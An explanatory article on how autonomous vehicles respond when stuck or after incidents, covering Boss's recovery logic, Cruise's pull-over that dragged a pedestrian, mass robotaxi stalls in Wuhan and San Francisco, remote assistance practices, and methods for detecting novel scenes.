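As programmed, the shuttle detected a real obstacle early and stopped smoothly at the set distance. City officials said that it "did what it was supposed to do", Fortune (2017) reported. But a fixed 3-metre gap doesn't allow for an obstacle that is still approaching. The lorry closed the gap at an average of only about 0.6 mph, so backing up slowly would probably have avoided it if the road behind was clear. Sounding the horn might also have worked.

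The horn control was on the hand-held controller, which was in a closed compartment at one end of the shuttle. The attendant told investigators that he had considered taking manual control but had very little time. Keolis didn't intend manual mode to be used in emergencies. Pressing the emergency button had made a quick escape even harder, because it turned off the motor and applied three types of brakes.

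The NTSB attributed the collision to the lorry driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It listed the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing cause. The shuttle had stopped as intended, but what it did next depended on the attendant, who didn't have the controller. Keolis then told attendants to keep the controller at hand throughout each trip.

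### How Boss got itself unstuck

Urmson's Carnegie Mellon team won the 2007 DARPA race with Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that had no attendant to steer it around obstacles. The team wrote a recovery system that tried small, low-risk manoeuvres first, then riskier ones if those failed.

The system started a recovery when the planner reported that it couldn't reach its current goal, or when Boss failed to move 10 metres towards the goal in 90 seconds. Each failure raised a number called the recovery level, and a higher level allowed manoeuvres further from the original plan. After a successful recovery, Boss returned to normal driving, but the software stored the recovery level. If Boss soon got stuck again, it could resume from that level instead of repeating manoeuvres that had already failed.

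The sequence depended on where Boss was:

- **In a lane:** Boss tried to reach a point 20 metres ahead, then points further on, up to about 40 metres. If it couldn't, it backed up 10 metres for a different view and tried again. After that it made a U-turn if there was a lane in the opposite direction. On a one-way road, it dropped the requirement to stay near its lane.
- **At an intersection:** Boss first allowed itself to use the whole intersection instead of a single smooth path across it. If that failed, it marked the exit as blocked and looked for another route. Only when it had run out of routes did it try to reach points beyond the intersection by driving off the road.
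- **In a car park or other open area:** Boss tried a pattern of nearby positions facing its goal, in case a different angle cleared a false obstacle or gave another vehicle time to move.

A separate timer handled cases the other rules didn't cover. If Boss hadn't moved at least a metre in five minutes, it chose a random nearby point, drove there and started again as if it had just been switched on.

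These rules helped with false obstacles as well as real ones. During qualifying, Boss backed off a kerb and raised a cloud of dust, which its software recorded as an obstacle. The dust was at the edge of a blind spot where the software didn't clear old obstacles, so the false obstacle remained after the dust had settled. A branch behind the car seemed to block the other direction. Boss turned its wheels and edged back and forth for about a minute until its sensors could confirm that the space was empty. The team then changed the software to clear obstacles in the blind spot as it did elsewhere.

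In the final, a software bug left Boss waiting behind a vehicle that had already driven away. The planner hadn't updated the other vehicle's position, so every new attempt to go forward failed. Eventually the recovery system had Boss make a U-turn, which added 2.7 kilometres to the trip but let it continue.

Boss finished the 85-kilometre (53-mile) course in 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds, about 19 minutes ahead of the second-placed car. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, three of them without human intervention. Boss averaged 22.5 km/h, and the team's simulations put its highest achievable average at 26.2 km/h, so delays slowed it relatively little. The team considered this robustness a key part of the win, but nobody reran the race without the recovery system to measure its effect.

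Some of Boss's recovery manoeuvres would be dangerous on a city street. A robotaxi that reversed, made U-turns or drove to random points among pedestrians could injure someone, when waiting would have caused only a harmless delay. Boss, by contrast, shared the course with ten other robots and about 50 cars with human drivers, and the organisers could pause the whole race. During one qualifying run, it crossed the centre line while recovering from a false prediction about other cars.

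### Stopped cars and emergency crews

A robotaxi that waits can also put people at risk. In San Francisco, Cruise's cars stopped where emergency crews needed to get through, and Koopman describes numerous incidents that caused tension between the company and the city before October 2023. He gives no count and doesn't separate cars that stopped because of a fault from those that stopped because of an unfamiliar scene.

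In August 2023 a long line of Cruise cars came to a standstill in the North Beach neighbourhood. That month, about a week after the state expanded the company's permission to carry paying passengers, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

The collision and the blocked road were different kinds of failure, but both show why a fallback has to take account of what other people need to do. If a stopped car blocks a fire engine, the fire can do more harm while the car waits. A human driver can reverse, mount the kerb or follow a firefighter's gestures. Cruise's explanation that its cars erred on the side of caution holds only if staying still is the cautious choice.

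Koopman speculates that criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars leave the road quickly after an incident. Such quick movement made the company's worst crash more serious.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

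Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined the two firms' timelines to reconstruct the crash.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
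| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | It registers wheel slip and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent found that the Cruise car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The distances make this plausible, but the margin is small. Stopping from 18.4 mph at 7 metres per second squared takes about 4.8 metres, which leaves a fifth of a second for the brakes to respond. The car had also sped up while she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her, although the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision.

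The software stopped tracking her continuously after the Nissan hit her. The car braked because it detected something in the road ahead, without reliably classifying it as a person. An obstacle check that ignores what the object is can be enough to trigger the brakes, as it was here, but it can't determine whether it is safe to move again. For that, the software had to detect that the car had hit a person and locate her.

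The Cruise robotaxi's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of the area near its bumper, and the collision system recorded a hit on the side. Cruise's design allowed the car to pull over after a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports three errors that led the car to do this instead of making an emergency stop. The car failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

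Because of a mapping error, the software didn't register that the car was already in the outermost lane, according to CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision*. CarExpert adds that the error contributed to the decision to move but wasn't a leading cause. The car was trying to reach a safer place, though it had little to gain from moving.

The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman for about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. Her body held the car back until a wheel spun. The software treated the wheelspin as a fault in the car's motion and ended the pull-over, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

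The mistake was assuming that moving to the side of the road would reduce the risk. It usually does for a car with a flat tyre and a clear view. After a collision with something the software can't identify, someone is far more likely to be under or beside the car, so *m* in the earlier calculation is much larger. Waiting on a 25 mph street would have carried comparatively little risk of being hit from behind. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving.

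Exponent found no hardware or software fault behind the crash. The system worked as Cruise had designed it to, but it relied on an inaccurate model of the scene. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that after a crash, a car should locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves again.

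On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the pull-over had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, and accused Cruise of failing to disclose the manoeuvre at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had tried to show officials the full video but hadn't pointed out the dragging, and that internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it. The firm found no evidence of intent to mislead regulators. Cruise paid for the investigation and the lawyers didn't interview the regulators, so that conclusion is less reliable than the timeline, which comes largely from the car's data.

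In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. It later said that it had updated its software to fix the problem.

### A hundred robotaxis stop in Wuhan

Pulling over made the San Francisco crash worse, but robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan caused problems by failing to pull over. On the evening of 31 March 2026, vehicles from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped across the city. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

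In a video, a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some had stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

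*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, though police reported no injuries. The robotaxis' hazard lights were flashing, but hazard lights are little help to a driver on a fast road if the car ahead is stationary and the next lane is full.

The official explanation, a suspected "system failure", doesn't identify the part that failed. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, attributes the halt to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. This would explain why so many cars (about 80 to 100, according to the article) stopped on the same evening. But the article names no investigation as its source, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

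If the account is right, the cars followed their fallback, which was badly suited to a fault that affected the whole fleet. A company can send staff to collect one broken-down car fairly quickly. But if ten crews each needed 20 minutes to clear a car, including the drive to reach it, removing 100 cars would take more than three hours. Each car would remain a hazard until it was removed, and the traffic jams would slow the crews down. Many of Waymo's cars had also stalled during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

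China reportedly stopped issuing new permits for automated vehicles in April, preventing companies from adding robotaxis or expanding to other cities. The Standard published this report in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify it. Baidu's service in Wuhan also stopped, and most of its cars there were still parked under covers in early July. San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China was authorising robotaxis again.

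China has also drafted a mandatory safety standard that addresses this kind of failure. According to 凤凰网, the draft, completed on 16 June 2026, requires an automated vehicle to handle an unstable connection or a loss of remote assistance by itself, using a reasonable control strategy. The word "reasonable" leaves some room for argument, as it does in Nevada's law. But a car that has lost only its data link still has working sensors, brakes and steering, so it should normally be able to reach the roadside or the next exit before stopping.

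## Asking a person for help

When a robotaxi's software can't find an acceptable way forward, it can send a question over its data link to a person in an operations centre, possibly on another continent. The person replies with advice or permission, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. This is called remote assistance. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The companies' replies describe the process in unusual detail, although each described its own system and most withheld some details as trade secrets.

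### One request from start to finish

Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. The remote staff help with situations that call for human judgement, such as an unusual road closure.

Motional, a robotaxi developer, gives the example of a car that comes across unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up area. The car stops and sends a request to the company's centre in Las Vegas, with information about the scene and a proposed plan. The person who answers can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked area. The car then checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and doesn't proceed if something is in the way.

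At Waymo, software assigns each request to an available agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. Agents can watch live video from the car's outside cameras (Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an agent answers.

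All seven companies claimed that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on their replies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A remote agent had given the car incorrect information.

The car's own check works best against physical hazards such as cyclists, which the car can detect without help. The check is less useful when the car has sent the question because its software can't interpret the scene. If the software can't determine whether a bus is loading children, it has little basis for rejecting a person's wrong answer.

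### Remote driving and roadside help

In remote driving, a person operates the steering, accelerator and brakes over the data link. Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff don't do this. Tesla allows it as a last resort. Its staff can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to move it out of a dangerous position.

Seven weeks before Tesla's reply, its vice-president Lars Moravy told a Senate hearing that nobody could access the driving controls from outside the vehicle. The two statements may be compatible, because Tesla says the car's software has to grant access first. But anyone who heard only the testimony could reasonably have concluded that Tesla had no remote driving.

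Advice can also come close to driving. A Waymo tool lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road, at 2 mph and with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

If remote help fails, a company can send a crew to drive the car or tow it away. This works even when the car's computer or data link has failed, as long as the crew can get through the traffic.

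### What the companies disclose

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way network delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 to the car |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
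| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

None of the companies disclosed how often their vehicles get help. Only Waymo said how many people it has on duty. It has about 70 at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

Markey's office treats the delays as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels about 4 metres in that time. But the office acknowledges that no research has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance, in which the vehicle handles its own emergency braking and is often stationary. The time a person takes to look at the scene and reply matters much more than these delays. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

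Half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, which Markey also criticised. They need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one, but Waymo trains them in the road rules where its cars operate, and a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex emergencies. The extra delay from abroad, a tenth of a second, probably makes little difference to advice. Knowledge of American traffic law could matter more, as the school bus case suggests, but Markey's office doesn't establish where that agent worked or what licence they held.

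### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose a fleet has 800 vehicles, each vehicle sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds of a person's time. That makes 24,000 seconds of work every hour, enough to keep about 7 people constantly busy. If each vehicle sent ten requests an hour, the fleet would need about 67 people.

These numbers leave no slack. Requests arrive irregularly, so a company that hired exactly enough people for the average would often have cars waiting. A standard formula gives the average wait:

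$$W = \frac{C\,s}{n-a}$$

Here *s* is the time each request takes, *n* is the number of people on duty and *a* is the number that the work would keep constantly busy. *C* is the chance that everyone is busy when a request arrives. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that some take longer than others. For the fleet with one request per vehicle per hour, it gives these results:

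| People on duty | Share of their time spent on requests | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 1.6 seconds |
| 9 | 74% | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 83% | 12 seconds |
| 7 | 95% | 78 seconds |

Going from ten people to nine adds about two seconds to the wait, but going from eight to seven adds more than a minute, because only spare capacity can clear a backlog. Ten extra requests take one person five minutes to handle. Ten people on duty have 3.3 people's worth of spare capacity, so they clear that backlog in about a minute and a half. Seven people have only a third of one person's capacity to spare, so they take 15 minutes.

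Even a generous margin won't help if the same surprise affects the whole fleet. Cars normally run into blocked lanes independently of one another, so the total number of requests for help stays fairly steady. But a power cut or an earthquake makes many cars request help with the same problem at once.

Suppose ten people are on duty when every car starts needing help once every six minutes of driving. Together they can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If no car can continue without an answer, about 680 of the 800 cars will be stuck at any moment, each for about 34 minutes. In practice, some cars would resolve the problem themselves, but the others would get in one another's way.

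### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reports that the utility, PG&E, said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as drivers are supposed to. But they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

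In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) says the cars had no notable trouble during the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stayed at dark intersections while they waited. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and restarted most of it the next day. Waymo doesn't explain in the filing why the surge came so late. Nightfall may have made the intersections harder to interpret, but that is a guess.

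The Star carried a New York Times report that the power cut left "nearly 1,600 Waymos frozen for at least two minutes". That figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds between noon and 11 p.m., an average of almost two for each of the 829 Waymo vehicles that drove in the affected area during those hours.

The commission counts a stop of this kind only if the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary. It also says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or another stationary vehicle. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so crews had to retrieve a vehicle after fewer than 64 of them. The filing doesn't say how long the stops lasted on average or at most, which would better show how much traffic the cars held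 up.

Waymo was slow to release even these numbers. On 9 January its representative declined to tell the commission how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company voluntarily disclosed the stops three weeks later.

Waymo hasn't disclosed how many requests arrived or how many people were on duty that evening. If about 70 were on duty, as in February, and each answer took 30 seconds, they could have handled about ten requests an hour from each of the 829 cars. But that would have left nobody to help Waymo's cars in other cities, and not every agent is certified to answer every type of question.

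Some experts suspected that the delays occurred because the cars had lost contact with their remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the volume of requests and doesn't mention a lost connection, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

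A calculation suggests why the marking could help. When the software detects no lit lamp on a signal, either the signal has no power or the software has missed a lit lamp. Suppose that on a normal day 1 signal in 10,000 has no power, and that the software misses a lit lamp equally rarely. The two explanations are then about equally likely, and a wrong guess could send the car through a red light. If nine in ten signals in the area have lost power, the odds that this one has no power rise to about 90,000 to 1, and the car has much less reason to ask a person for help.

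The marking has to be removed promptly when the power returns, or a car that fails to detect a red light could assume the signal is still out. The marking also helps only with blackouts. The gridlock of 4 July 2026 came months after Waymo announced these changes, and dark signals were not among the reported causes.

### Does remote help hide unsolved problems?

Koopman told the New York Times that Waymo had responded to unfamiliar situations by handing control to remote operators instead of solving the underlying problems. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo replies that the car always keeps control and that its requests for help per mile have fallen substantially.

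Waymo's published numbers show that its staff can't be secretly driving the cars for most of each trip. With 70 people on duty around the clock and 400,000 paid trips a week, staff have less than two minutes per trip on average, even if they never take a break. But that is enough time for several short answers, so they could still be helping often.

A car that rarely needs help can still depend on it. If it gets stuck once in a hundred trips and only a person can get it moving again, the service can't run for long without that person. The December power cut showed this kind of dependence, although the cars crossed most of the dark traffic signals.

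The companies say they learn from requests. Motional uses human-reviewed paths as training data, and says unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. That suggests progress with obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other types of request increased, and Motional doesn't give the total number of requests.

Waymo argues that a raw count of requests would be a poor measure of its software, because the car resolves most of them without an answer. The objection is fair, but Waymo could meet it by publishing the share of trips that couldn't continue without advice. Waymo says such data would help its competitors. Critics also point out that remote help is useless when a car doesn't detect a problem, because it never requests help.

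### Lost connections and emergency calls

A car that loses its connection can't get advice. Aurora, Motional, Waymo and Zoox say their vehicles can then pull over or come to a safe stop by themselves, and Nuro says its vehicles reach "a safe state". The Baidu cars that halted in Wuhan reportedly lost their connection and stopped where they were. Pulling over is also harder for a whole fleet than for one car. At 6 metres each, Waymo's 829 vehicles would have needed about 5 kilometres of free kerb.

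Emergency crews need a way to reach the company, too. During the San Francisco power cut, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand. At a hearing in March, a city supervisor described fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

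Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* that California's DMV approved new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, compared with the 53-minute wait. A small dedicated team should be able to do this for 31 calls in a day, provided the company doesn't also assign that team to stuck cars.

The rules also let local officials send an electronic order to keep automated vehicles out of an emergency zone, because a quick answer alone doesn't move a vehicle. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* explains that fleets must leave the zone within two minutes and that vehicles must have a manual override. The two-minute limit may be hard to meet in gridlock. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the rules set training and licensing standards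 for remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles.

There is less agreement about federal rules. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Markey plans a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff and on delay in remote operations. San Francisco's mayor has backed another bill that would require a staffed hotline for emergency responders.

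Passengers have no similar guarantee. In January Waymo asked the utilities commission not to set a response time for customer support, arguing there was no sign of unreasonably long waits. In May Elliot Slade pressed the support button when his Waymo swerved through cones in a motorway construction zone. He said nobody answered until the car had left the motorway.

That same month, the commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams and its communication with passengers. San Diego's transit agency had already objected to Waymo's planned expansion, citing the December power cut, but the staff ruled that safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion on 14 August, six weeks after the Fourth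 of July gridlock.

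## Noticing that a situation is new

Remote staff can't help a car that misreads a scene with high confidence, because the car never sends them a request. In a New York Times article that The Star carried, the safety engineer Philip Koopman said that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation" and is then "prone to overconfidence and spectacularly stupid failure".

Koopman is concerned about a car that meets something unusual and treats it as ordinary, so that nothing prompts its planner or remote staff to intervene. The popular picture shows the opposite error, in which a car treats a drifting bag as unusual and stops for it. The error that concerns Koopman becomes more frequent as fleets grow, because more cars in more cities come across more things that the developers didn't prepare for.

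Waymo's spokeswoman Sandy Karp replied that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded, but she gave no figures. The total number of incidents could still rise, because Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 by the summer of 2026. The rate per car would have to fall by more than 80% to keep the total steady. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, said the goal was for the cars to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before". He also cited the company's record of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But that record covers all driving, most of it routine, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave in unfamiliar situations.

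### Putting a number on surprise

If software predicts what will happen next and attaches probabilities to its predictions, engineers can calculate how surprising an observation is. The simplest measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the software gave to what it then observed:

$$S(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An event the software considered certain scores 0, the result of a coin toss scores 0.69, and a 1-in-100 event scores 4.6.

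The score depends on how precise the prediction was. Suppose the software predicts a pedestrian's position with a bell-shaped distribution whose standard deviation is *σ*. An error of *e* metres then adds *e*²/(2*σ*²) nats, compared with a perfect prediction. If the pedestrian is 0.8 metres from the predicted spot and *σ* is 0.2 metres, the error adds 8 nats. If *σ* is 0.8 metres, it adds half a nat. Vague predictions therefore rarely produce a high surprise score, but they require the planner to leave more room around everyone.

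This measure also gives high scores to details that don't matter. If the chance of seeing a particular number plate on a passing car were one in a million, seeing it would score 13.8 nats, three times as much as the 1-in-100 event. Yet the plate gives the planner no reason to do anything differently.

A second measure avoids this by comparing the software's beliefs before and after the observation:

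$$D = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(h \mid x)}{p(h)}$$

Here *h* is a possible explanation or outcome, *p*(*h*) is the belief in it before observing *x*, and *p*(*h* | *x*) is the belief in it afterward. This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A number plate scores zero because seeing it doesn't change any belief about where the car is going.

Suppose the software gives a woman at the kerb a 0.01 probability of crossing. She then turns towards the road and leans forward, and the probability rises to 0.6. The probability that she will wait falls from 0.99 to 0.4, so the surprise is

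$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.01} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.99} \approx 2.46 - 0.36 = 2.1 \text{ nats}$$

The belief changes this much only if someone about to cross is roughly 150 times as likely to make the movement as someone who is waiting.

The second measure covers only the possibilities the software already has, a weakness that bears directly on Koopman's argument. Suppose a program can describe a road only as "wet" or "dry". When the car reaches a flooded underpass on a rainy day, the probability the program assigns to "wet" rises from 0.95 to 0.99. That is a surprise of only about 0.02 nats, even though the flood could carry the car away. The program needs either a "flooded" category or some way to detect that none of its categories fits.

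### How surprise affects human drivers

Waymo's researchers have used surprise to model how quickly people react. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), Engström, Liu and colleagues argue that a driver's response time varies. In a laboratory, an experimenter can switch on a light and measure how long a driver takes to brake. On the road, there is often no clear moment to start timing from, because the car ahead may begin to slow so gently that its driver hardly seems to be braking.

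Their model starts with what the driver expects, for example that the car ahead will keep moving. The driver responds once enough evidence against this expectation has built up. The team fitted a simple version to crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. People reviewing the recordings judged when the conflicting evidence began and when it became clear. Drivers generally took longer to respond when the evidence built up slowly. Because this version relied on human judgement, it didn't test whether a score in nats could predict the response times. A follow-up, *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), calculated surprise directly, using a learned model that predicts how traffic will move.

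Waymo then used the response-time model to simulate an attentive, unimpaired driver. The company reported in 2022 that, in its own simulations of 16 fatal crashes that began with someone else's mistake, this driver avoided 10 and Waymo's software avoided 12. The crashes involved familiar kinds of conflict, such as another driver running a red light, so the test doesn't address Koopman's criticism.

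### Ways to detect novelty

The cheapest novelty detector is the confidence score that perception software already produces. A typical network gives each label a raw score *z* and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a network's raw scores for "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist" are 5, 1 and 0, it reports a car with 97.6% confidence. Scores of −5, −9 and −10 give the same 97.6%, because the confidence depends only on the differences between the scores. An object that hardly resembles any of the three can therefore get the same confidence as an ordinary car. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that looked like static to people but that a network labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. One partial remedy is to use the overall size of the raw scores as well as their differences.

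Another approach is to train several networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and compare their outputs. Suppose two networks estimate the probability that the road ahead is drivable. If both output 0.55, the scene is probably ambiguous in a familiar way. If one outputs 0.95 and the other 0.15, the average is still 0.55, but the disagreement suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. However, five networks need about five times as much computing power as one, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. If the data included no floods, all five may classify a flooded road as merely wet, with high confidence.

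A detector can also compress a camera image into a short code and then rebuild the image from it. A network trained on ordinary streets should rebuild them well and make larger errors with unfamiliar objects. But the error also depends on how complicated the image is. An unfamiliar sheet of calm water could produce a smaller error than a familiar tree, because the water is mostly smooth and the tree has thousands of leaves. Nalisnick and colleagues found a related problem in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). Networks trained to estimate the probability of everyday photographs gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which they had never been trained on, than to everyday photographs.

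Some detectors instead measure how far a new scene is from the training data. The network describes each scene with a list of numbers, *x*, and one common measure of distance is

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

where *μ* is the average of the training scenes and *Σ* describes how the numbers vary together. With a single number, *D* is simply how many standard deviations the scene is from the average. The measure works only if the numbers capture whatever makes the scene unusual. A network trained to find vehicles may discard most of what distinguishes a puddle from a flood, and then the two scenes end up close together.

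All four methods can miss a scene in which every object is ordinary but the combination isn't. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lorry carrying traffic lights. Perception software can correctly detect the lights, but the planner may then obey them even though they are cargo. The researchers turned the list of detected objects into text and asked a language model whether anything in the scene could mislead the vehicle. This method uses general knowledge that driving datasets don't need to contain. But the language model can't reason about an object that is missing from the description, and at 30 mph the car travels 13 metres for every second it waits for an answer.

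### How a detector can bring back the nervous vehicle

Researchers often compare novelty detectors by setting each one to catch 95% of the novel examples in a test collection and counting how many familiar examples it wrongly flags. A detector that flags 1% of familiar examples would look excellent in such a test but could be unusable on a real road.

Suppose a car checks for novelty once a second and meets something truly novel once every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of driving. The table shows the results for a detector that catches 95% of these events.

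| Familiar scenes wrongly flagged | False alarms per car per hour | False alarms per real detection | False alarms per hour in a fleet of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | About 1,050 | 28,800 |
| 0.1% | 3.6 | About 105 | 2,880 |
| 0.001% | 0.036 | About 1 | 29 |

If the car stopped at every alarm from the first detector, it would make a needless stop every 100 seconds, like the overcautious vehicle of the popular picture. If the cars asked a person for help instead, the fleet would send 28,800 requests an hour, and ten remote staff could answer only 1,200.

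In practice, false alarms would come in bursts, because a street that looks odd keeps looking odd until the car leaves it. That would reduce the number of separate stops, but a single mural might set off the detector in every car that passes it. The company could have a person check the mural once and mark it on the map.

The more basic difficulty is that unfamiliarity isn't a reliable sign of danger. A parade float may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to drive around, while a flooded road can look much like a wet one. The vehicle still weighs a needless stop against a collision, but it has to estimate the harm from something it can't identify.

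### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and flowing water pulled it in. KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* reports that 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain fell at the city's airport that day. Waymo paused its service in San Antonio.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at a lower speed. Waymo describes the defect as software that may slow for such water on faster roads but not stop. A better novelty detector might therefore have added little, because the car had already detected the possible hazard and the error was in how it responded.

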